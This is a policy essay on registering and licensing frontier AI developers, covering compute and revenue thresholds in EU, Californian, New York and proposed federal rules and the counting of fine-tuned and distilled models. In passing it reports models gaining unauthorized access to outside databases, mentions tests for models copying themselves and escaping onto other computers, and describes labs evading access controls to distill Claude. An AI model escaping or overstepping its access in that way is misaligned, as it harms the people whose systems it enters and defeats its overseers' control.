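# Licensing and Registering Frontier AI Developers to Limit the Spread of Dangerous AI

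## What registering or licensing an AI developer means

Registration and licensing are two ways for a government to oversee the companies that build the most capable AI models. Registration requires a developer to tell the government who it is and what it is building, but it doesn't need permission to continue. Under licensing, a developer must get permission before it trains or releases a model, and the government can refuse the license or withdraw it later. Supporters of both want to keep dangerous AI abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, from spreading to more people, an aim that arms-control specialists call nonproliferation.

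### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its day. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarize a contract and answer questions about chemistry. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model partly by its danger, as a highly capable model that *could* severely threaten public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it has been built and tested, and sometimes not even then. A rule that required proof of danger would therefore start too late.

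The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a frontier AI model into stages. Developers first gather and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the model starts as a network of random numbers, called weights, which an algorithm adjusts to make the model's predictions more accurate. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training uses less computing but a lot of human labor. Developers train the model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or score its answers and adjust it to favor the better ones (reinforcement learning). According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a model gains much of its skill at science problems and code through reinforcement learning, and also learns to behave like a helpful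 assistant.

A company can release a model only to its own staff, sell access to it while keeping the weights on the company's servers, or publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 3,200 years on one chip performing 10^15 operations per second, or about 58 days on 20,000 such chips. Compute is attractive to regulators because a company planning a run of that size has to buy or rent the chips beforehand, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models for notification and closer testing, and basing the choice of safeguards on those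 later checks.

Compute is a rough measure of danger. Epoch AI, a research group, considers it a useful proxy for capability, but better training methods extract more capability from the same number of operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) quotes Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

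### What a register does, and what a license adds

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose one of the simplest kinds of register, a government database of frontier models to which developers report before public release. They deliberately exclude licensing and mandatory standards. Much of the register's value is legal. A business that registers as a corporation must name someone to accept lawsuits on its behalf, so courts and agencies know where to send the papers. A regulator who wanted to question or fine an AI developer would start from the same kind of entry.

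Registers in other industries vary widely in what they require. Chemical suppliers in the European Union must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and must submit safety data. American laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. McKernon and colleagues note that officials in this program also inspect laboratories and check the backgrounds of key staff. Anderljung and colleagues cite the same program as an example of approval at the development stage, which makes it close to a license. Whatever a scheme is called, it is a license if the government can refuse permission.

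A government can license three different things: the company, the training run or the release.

A company license works like a bank's authorization, in that it applies to the firm and covers whatever the firm builds. Withdrawing it would halt all of the firm's frontier work at once, which gives the regulator great leverage, but a regulator that has vetted a firm may still know little about its next model. A license for a training run must be granted before training starts. At that stage the regulator has only plans and forecasts to judge, though it can require good security before there is a model to steal. A release license resembles the approval of a new drug, since the regulator can test a finished product. By then, however, the developer may have been using the model internally for months, or someone may have stolen it.

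Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, uses Microsoft and OpenAI to illustrate how licensing might work at different stages. Microsoft would need a license for the data centers. OpenAI would need a second license to train a model in them and a third to offer the finished model to customers. A single license could also set conditions for every stage. Smith would not leave all licensing until release, because a rival country could steal a model trained on a badly secured computing cluster.

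### Where the idea came from

The best-known call for licensing came on May 16, 2023, at a hearing of a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license a reactor before anyone can build it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that AI tools of this kind should need a license too. Later, another senator asked the witnesses for specific reforms. The U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, quotes Altman's first proposal, "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could also revoke licenses. Altman also proposed audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as tests of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers.

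Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted existing agencies, rather than a new one, to regulate particular uses of AI, and conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need a license. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cope with such a vast technology. Altman narrowed the proposal considerably in his reply to Hirono, saying the license was meant for far more powerful systems that might follow, not for what models could do in 2023.

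*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared two months later, written by people at universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to make companies comply. It reserved licensing for the riskiest work, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and lighter measures looked inadequate. The paper and Altman thus agreed that licensing would be worth its burdens once models became more dangerous than those of 2023.

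That condition is much closer to being met now. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) points out that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how policy turned away from licensing and toward safety plans that companies write and publish themselves. It says official concern revived in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing American practice as a de facto licensing system, and in December *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported a full licensing proposal in Congress.

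### Why this is a light form of nonproliferation

The case for watching developers is that many more people can misuse a frontier model than can make one, because running a finished model is vastly cheaper than building it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Twenty leading companies signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, which gives some idea of how short a list of developers might be, while users number around a billion.

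A model is hard to control once it leaves its developer, and Anderljung and colleagues collected cases of this. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model, LLaMA, and let researchers apply for its weights. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model, for less than $600, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Later research found that the copy did not match ChatGPT. Still, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, called distillation, can spread advanced abilities even when the stronger model's weights stay secret. A register or a license applies earlier, while the model still has a single, identifiable owner.

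It is uncertain how long the list of owners will stay short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that distillation and methods for spreading a training run over many sites have made many projects less dependent on huge central computing facilities. Developers with less money can increasingly build powerful systems, and the regulator has to find each one that does.

Registering or licensing developers burdens very few people compared with the alternatives. Someone who chats with an AI model, owns a gaming computer or buys chips for weather forecasting never has to deal with the regulator. Tracking chips would mean recording everyone who buys or holds an advanced chip, whatever the purpose. Monitoring data centers would expose the work of customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Inspecting computers would be more intrusive still, because officials would look at the machines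 themselves, and if dangerous models ever ran on ordinary hardware, the inspections could reach offices and homes. Even a scheme confined to AI companies can become very detailed. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company log its computing workloads, including the chip-hours, user, model and data. The extra intrusion lets governments see developers who would never volunteer. A record of chips might reveal an undeclared cluster, whereas a register lists only developers who came forward or whom somebody noticed. But heavier monitoring can miss things too. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, concluded from Anthropic's compute figures that clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they cannot already. A reply cautioned that the figures cover *most* of the year's Claude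 models, so the strongest may well have used more.

### Five kinds of developer

How much a register or a license achieves depends on whom the regulator is dealing with. It helps to keep five cases apart.

- The known developer that complies is a company that the regulator can identify and reach, and that follows the rules. Google DeepMind can stand for this group. In 2026 it agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, evaluate its models before release, according to CSIS.
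- The known developer that cuts corners is just as easy to find, but it skips tests, shades its reports or ignores orders. Anderljung and colleagues imagine an extreme version: a company that keeps releasing models of real use to cybercriminals, with billions of dollars in damage, and disregards repeated instructions from the regulator.
- The unregistered developer works inside the country, meets the legal test and has not come forward. Picture an investment firm that rents chips and trains a very large model purely for its own trading. It sells no AI to anyone, and it may not even realize that the rules apply to it.
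- The foreign developer works under another government. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, is the obvious example for an American regulator.
- The covert project is work that a company, a state or a criminal group deliberately hides. An intelligence service might steal the weights of an American model and fine-tune it, in a closed military facility, for attacks on power grids. Altman touched on the general danger at the 2023 hearing, telling senators that building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once "would not go well".

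A developer can move from one group to another. The investment firm becomes a covert project if its managers learn that they must register and decide to conceal the model, and a company that dislikes the terms of its license may move its training abroad. A strict regime could push some developers to hide their models or move abroad, while a very mild one might keep them all on the register but change little about what they do.

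The value of a register or license depends on which of these five it would stop, and on whether the others could do enough damage to cancel the benefit.

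## Choosing which developers are covered

A law that requires frontier AI developers to register must define "frontier developer". Lawmakers can base the definition on how much compute a developer uses for training, what its models can do in tests, its revenue, or how much it spends on AI.

Each measure has an advantage. Compute gives regulators the earliest notice, before training starts. Test results are more closely tied than compute to the harms people fear, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen. Revenue is easy to check, since companies already report it to tax authorities, and a high revenue threshold exempts startups and universities. A spending threshold can cover a company that has rich investors but no customers. Most American laws and bills combine these measures, and which developers they cover depends heavily on whether a developer must meet all the criteria or only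 one.

### The lines in laws and bills

Under the European Union's AI Act, training compute alone can subject a developer to extra duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model does not carry this risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, for instance because of its test results or its number of users.

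California and New York set the threshold ten times higher and add a revenue test. Under California's SB 53 and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates (companies under common control with it) took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. In New York, only they have to file the statement that amounts to registration, and only they face the act's civil penalties.

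All revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI, so the investment firm in the earlier example, with its private trading model, could be a large frontier developer. The RAISE Act would not cover the firm if the model were trained only on market prices and could only forecast them, because the act applies only to models that are trained on broad data, produce general output and can adapt to many tasks. The act also exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities.

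The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July with colleagues from both parties, divides developers into finer tiers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Franklin's reason for the tiers: "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". A developer that passes 10^26 operations enters the lowest tier, even with no revenue. To reach a higher tier, it must pass both a revenue test and a spending test, each covering the previous 36 months.

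| Law or bill | Who is covered | Training compute | Company size, with affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Over 10^25 | No test |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Over 10^26 | No test |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Frontier developer | Over 10^26 | No test |
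| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Large frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Very large frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |

Different companies count as "large" under the state and federal size tests. A laboratory that passes the compute threshold, has $20 million in yearly revenue and spends $1 billion a year on AI would be "large" under the federal bill but not in New York, where the revenue threshold is $500 million. A software company with $600 million in yearly revenue that trained one frontier model for $300 million, and spent little else on AI, is "large" in New York but would be in the lowest federal tier.

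### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the compute for pretraining from two quantities. The parameters are, almost entirely, the model's weights. Tokens are the pieces into which a computer cuts text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The usual rule is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterward takes about four more.

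Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 operations, which is six times the European threshold but below the American one. The company then uses another 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Because both the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, the company is now a frontier developer.

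Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the rule applies to the active parameters, not the total. If the 500-billion-parameter model activated only 50 billion at a time, its pretraining would take 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold. The rule leaves out the extra arithmetic that very long texts require. It also fits reinforcement learning poorly, because the model writes many trial answers, at about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer may train on only some of them. The developer has to add up that work separately.

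A legislature would also have to decide which computing counts toward a model's total. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, lists several cases it would need to settle. Developers use existing models to write training material for new ones, and the law could count that computing or ignore it. Training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy, so some work happens twice. A company may try a new training method that turns out to add nothing. If models one day keep learning after release, all the computing that serves customers might count as training. Two states with the same threshold could treat these cases differently, so a model could be a frontier model in one state and not in the other.

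Such details mattered less when pretraining took roughly 99 percent of the compute. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers put the share of later training at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to grow. In the example above it is 45 percent. A developer close to the line has an incentive to choose the counting method that keeps it below, and outsiders can't easily challenge that choice. In a LessWrong reply, Vladimir Nesov recalled estimating that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took computing equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nesov halved the estimate after Anthropic published more about its compute. A regulator without access to the company's records would have to make similar guesses.

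### Why a fixed line ages

The threshold of 10^26 training operations was a guess about the next generation of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan trace its use in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill's supporters wanted to cover the models that would follow GPT-4 and its rivals, but no research showed that danger began at that threshold. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model could beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

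Two years later the exception had become common. Kaplan wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used "considerably less", as quoted by backslashN. An Anthropic employee confirmed that these figures already include reinforcement learning.

This doesn't exempt Anthropic from the law, because a single training run above the line makes a company a frontier developer, and Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models were above it. But some duties apply to each model separately. New York requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a *frontier model*, and a Claude model below 10^26 isn't one. A company whose models *all* stay under the line isn't a frontier developer in California or New York at all, even if it earns $10 billion a year and its models are as capable as Anthropic's.

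Improvements in training methods will push more models under the threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that pace holds, a level of ability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, 2,000 chips could finish a training run of that last size in 16 days. The European threshold of 10^25 would delay this only somewhat, since the same ability would drop below it after about 15 months.

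The sixfold figure is an estimate, and a laboratory that doesn't know the best methods will gain less than that. Slower progress changes the dates more than the conclusion. With a threefold gain each year, the two-year figure is about 1.1 × 10^25, still roughly a ninth of the American threshold.

Critics of SB 1047 worried that as computing got cheaper, more companies would be able to afford 10^26 operations, and a threshold meant for the frontier would end up covering ordinary firms. California's legislators responded by adding a second condition, that the compute for a covered model must cost at least $100 million. These critics and the people who think the threshold is too high both have a point, because they want it to do different things. A regulator who wants to watch only the most advanced companies should raise it as everyone's training runs grow, while one who wants to stop a particular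 dangerous ability from spreading should lower it as that ability gets cheaper to build.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act allows only the first of these. It gives the responsible official, an under secretary of commerce, the power to "increase" the compute line and the money lines, and requires a review at least every two years of whether an increase is warranted. The official must also take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account, even though these are the best reason for a lower line. This is a serious flaw in a law about catastrophic risk, but replacing "increase" with "change" would easily fix it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its line in response to such advances. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act, and this clause is the first thing to check in it.

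A lower threshold has vocal opponents. In October 2026, a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post by David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, predicting that the proposal would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks argued that compliance costs would burden smaller developers and favor rich ones, and that the leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

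Sacks is probably right that a 10^25 line would reach many more companies over time. The comparison with 10^27 is less persuasive, because it uses the largest models as the standard, and many of a leading company's products fall below 10^26 by Kaplan's figures. The burden on a startup that crosses the line also depends on what the law then requires. Giving the government a name, an address and a short description of the model would be a very small burden, but the objection is much stronger if the startup has to pay for yearly audits. That favors a low line for registration and a higher one for the expensive duties.

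### Why tests alone come too late

If compute is a poor guide to danger, a law could instead cover developers based on what their models can do. It might cover any developer whose model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, however little compute went into the model. Such a rule would not become outdated the way a compute threshold does.

As with a release license, a model must exist before anyone can test it, and by then someone may have stolen it. Testing partway through training helps only a little. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training, and that some may not be settled until training ends or later. The result also depends on how long the tester lets the model think. Reasoning models such as o1 do better on many tasks when they have more time, so the same model could pass a test for dangerous abilities with little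 computing power and fail it with more.

A rule of this kind would also discourage testing, because a bad result would bring the company under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public still learns most of what it knows about dangerous abilities from developers. A legislature can avoid the problem by using compute as the first filter, as *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends, and requiring tests of every model above the threshold. This only works for models that reach the threshold.

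Pretraining loss might give earlier warning. It measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which is where o1's large improvement came from. Both were discussing voluntary limits. A law using such limits would also have to require every developer to measure loss on the same text, since some texts are much easier to predict than others.

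### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company, because they think it is a mistake to search for the right property of a model. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they suggest that a legislature could instead count only spending on compute.

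They compare AI companies with banks. The United States regulates drugs largely product by product, which works because a pill doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank stops managing its risks, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. Frontier AI looks more like banking, because a safe model may become unsafe within months if the company connects it to new tools or attackers find a way around its safeguards.

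Some dangers come from how a developer operates rather than from any single model. A developer might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its security systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each far below the compute threshold, on a task that one large model couldn't manage. A law that covers the company can deal with all of these. It also avoids disputes over when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company can report on all its models at regular intervals.

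Legislatures can follow company spending more easily than training methods, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer changes than a compute threshold. In 2025 they counted five to ten frontier firms in the United States. A company might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but courts and bank regulators have long experience with this tactic, and laws that count affiliates together already block its simplest form.

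The best reply is that a law aimed at big companies will miss small, rich or secretive ones. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, shows the problem with revenue tests. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product to sell. A laboratory with billions of dollars and no revenue can't be a "large frontier developer" under New York's law, so it doesn't have to join the state's register. The FRONTIER Act counts spending but also requires $50 million in revenue. A laboratory that spent $5 billion over three years and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, which the bill's public register doesn't cover.

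Joining the tests with "or" would close this gap. A law could cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations *or* spends more than $1 billion a year on AI. It would then cover a laboratory with no customers, a large company whose efficient models all stay below the compute threshold, and the investment firm, if it spent enough on general-purpose AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention "or" rules as one of the options. A private company doesn't have to publish its accounts, so the regulator might still not know that it had passed $1 billion. But a company can hardly spend that much on AI without chip sellers, data-center owners or banks noticing.

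An "or" rule still fails to cover a small laboratory with good methods. A firm that spent some hundreds of millions of dollars building one leading model and did little else could stay under $1 billion, and with efficient training it could also stay under 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this. They write that if models well behind the frontier become able to help many people build biological weapons, covering the leading companies may not be adequate, though they think it would still be necessary. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

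Efficiency gains could soon let developers build dangerous models without reaching a spending threshold. Suppose the compute for a dangerous model costs $300 million today. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the compute for an equally capable model would cost about $8 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add to the bill, but hardly enough to reach $1 billion. A spending threshold can continue to cover the leading companies for years because they spend more each year, but as a way to restrict a particular dangerous ability, it becomes outdated as quickly as a compute threshold.

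## Counting split, distilled and fine-tuned models

A compute threshold also needs a rule about whose computing to count, because many models build on another company's work. A developer may continue training a model that another company began, distill a large model into a small one, or download an open-weight model and fine-tune it. That developer can end up with a very capable model after doing only a small part of the computing behind it.

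New York's RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) differ in how they treat these cases. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the AI Act. In the table, "synthetic data" means training material that a model writes, and a "teacher" is the model whose outputs a distilled "student" learns from.

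| Computing | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own earlier runs on the model | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Another company's original run | Counts toward the model, probably not toward the developer | Counts toward the model, unclear for the developer | Counts, but a company that modifies the model usually has duties only if it adds more than a third |
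| Writing synthetic data | No express rule | No express rule | Counts if the data are private |
| Training the teacher | No express rule | No express rule | Doesn't count |
| Answering users after release | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

### Training shared among runs or companies

The New York State Legislature defined "frontier model" and "frontier developer" separately. A model's computing total includes every later material modification, so a company that trains a model in five stages has to add up the computing used in all five. But a person is a frontier developer only if that person has used, or intends to use, enough computing on the model to pass the threshold.

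Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. Company B, which has no tie to A, downloads the model and trains it further with 2 × 10^25 operations. The resulting model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, so it is a frontier model in New York. But neither company used more than 10^26 operations itself, so on the plainest reading neither is a frontier developer, and nobody would have a duty to report on the model.

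The answer changes if A and B planned the work together, because New York's definition of a "person" includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", and a group that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. This should cover partners or sister companies that divide one training run, if the state can show they cooperated. It doesn't cover strangers who build on each other's published work, as happens in much open-weight development.

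The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the FRONTIER Act, has almost the same counting rule but a vaguer definition of the developer. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets" the threshold. B is exempt, as in New York, if those words refer to the entity's own computing, but is a frontier developer if they refer to the model's total. A court would probably prefer the narrower reading, because the wider one would also cover a student who spends a weekend fine-tuning a downloaded frontier model. Company A is exempt on either reading, since the model it trained stayed below the threshold.

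The July text has other gaps. It adds up the revenue and spending of affiliates but not their compute, and its definitions have no equivalent of New York's "acting in concert". Two subsidiaries could each do half of a large run without either clearly passing 10^26. Read literally, the bill treats companies as affiliates only when one controls another "through an intermediary", which leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. It also counts computing for any "substantial modification", but defines that phrase as a change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, which takes no training compute. These look like drafting mistakes, and a few words would fix each.

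The European guidelines are more thorough about work inside one company. They count a model from the start of its large pretraining run, and treat everything the company later does to it, or pays someone else to do, as part of the same model. If a developer merges the weights of several models, or starts from existing weights, it must include the computing that produced them. Five models trained with 3 × 10^24 operations each, merged into one, would therefore count as 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold.

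Even a careful count is approximate. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 percent, so a reported 9 × 10^24 could be almost 1.2 × 10^25. That tolerance is reasonable for a developer forecasting an unfinished run, but it also means that a regulator can learn very little from small differences near the threshold.

### Fine-tuning another company's model

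Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes a "provider", the AI Act's word for a developer with legal duties, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because such effects are hard to judge, the guidelines offer a numerical test, under which the company normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

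Company A's model used nine times the European compute threshold, so A has the full set of duties if it offers the model in the EU. A third of A's compute is 3 × 10^25. Company B used 2 × 10^25, so it isn't a provider. But if A never published its figure and B can't estimate it, the Commission uses the legal threshold of 10^25 instead, a third of which is about 3.3 × 10^24. B used six times that, so it would be a provider and would have to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. B's duties thus depend on whether A disclosed its figure, which gives B a good reason to ask for it.

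The one-third test also leaves a gap just below the threshold. If the original developer used 8 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company added 2.5 × 10^24, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25. Neither would have to notify the Commission under the numerical tests, because the original model was below the European threshold and the second company added less than a third. A series of small modifications by different companies could take a model much further above the threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model, but only if someone noticed it.

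The Commission made the test relative because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more computing than training a small one on it. A fixed threshold would have been harsh on companies that adapt large models. But the danger of a modification isn't proportional to its share of the original computing. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning an open-weight model quickly made a material difference to its capabilities, using data sets that weren't especially large and far less than a third of the original computing.

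The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high bar as a benefit because it lets most companies adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. The high bar is probably right for a register too, since thousands of people and firms fine-tune models and a list of them all would no longer be short. But a register that leaves them out needs another way to address dangerous fine-tuning. One possible way is to hold the original company responsible for foreseeing the risks of smaller changes, including those that strangers make to weights it has published. The guidelines imply this responsibility, since they shift duties to the modifier after a very large change on the grounds that the original company couldn't have foreseen the new risks.

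### What a distilled model inherits

Distillation is harder to count because the student may contain none of the teacher's weights. Suppose a teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and its student took 5 × 10^24. The teacher is a frontier model under both American texts. Neither text's definitions mention distillation, and a new model that learns from another's answers isn't a modification of a "preceding foundation model" in any ordinary sense. The student's total therefore includes only its own 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the American threshold.

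Under the European guidelines, a developer that distills a model need not count the compute used to train the teacher model, but it must count the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher, including answers it threw away. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Publicly accessible data are exempt because a developer may be unable to tell them from other public text.

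The compute spent on answers the developer discards can push a student model over the threshold. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token. If a teacher with 200 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, of which the developer keeps one trillion, generating all of them takes 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 4 × 10^24 operations. Added to the student's other 5 × 10^24 operations, this brings its total to 9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. If the teacher had 300 billion active parameters, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer would have to notify the Commission.

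A distilled model's duties also depend on who makes it. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of one model's life, and names distillation as one reason for defining a model so broadly. A company that distills its own frontier model therefore probably cannot present the student as unrelated. A different company that made the same student would have only the AI Act's basic duties, such as a copyright policy, unless the Commission designated the student because its abilities matched those of the most advanced models. The basic duties generally begin at 10^23 operations.

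In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 along with smaller open-weight student models that it had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and published scores that indicate how much of R1's ability the students kept. On a hard American mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9. On graduate-level science questions, the scores were 71.5, 62.1 and 33.8. The 32-billion-parameter student thus scored around nine-tenths as high as R1, and the smallest between a third and a half as high.

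Those results don't apply directly to a student with a fortieth of the teacher's compute. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student was built on a model that, by the six-operations rule, had taken roughly as much pretraining compute as the one beneath R1, so it began with plenty of knowledge of its own. Test scores can also miss weaknesses outside mathematics and science. A student with much less training would probably keep less of the teacher's ability overall, though perhaps a good deal in the subject it studied. Without distillation, if algorithms improve sixfold each year, it would take about two years before 5 × 10^24 operations were enough to match the teacher. A regulator would need to know how much distillation shortens that delay.

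Leaving the teacher model's training compute out of a distilled model's total is a defensible way to count. Chatbot text is all over the web, and if every model that learned from it inherited the chatbot's compute, almost every new model would count as a frontier model. But the exclusion makes a low compute figure weak evidence that a distilled model is harmless.

### The disputes over copying

American companies say that foreign developers already distill their models on a large scale. OpenAI raised this suspicion in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) attributes that month's complaints to Google, OpenAI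 and Anthropic.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about one percent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three Chinese laboratories. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

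In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses, according to Ofonagoro (2026) in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. A later count in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Most of the misuse in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) involved its less powerful models, but one distillation case reached a model of the Fable or Mythos class. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

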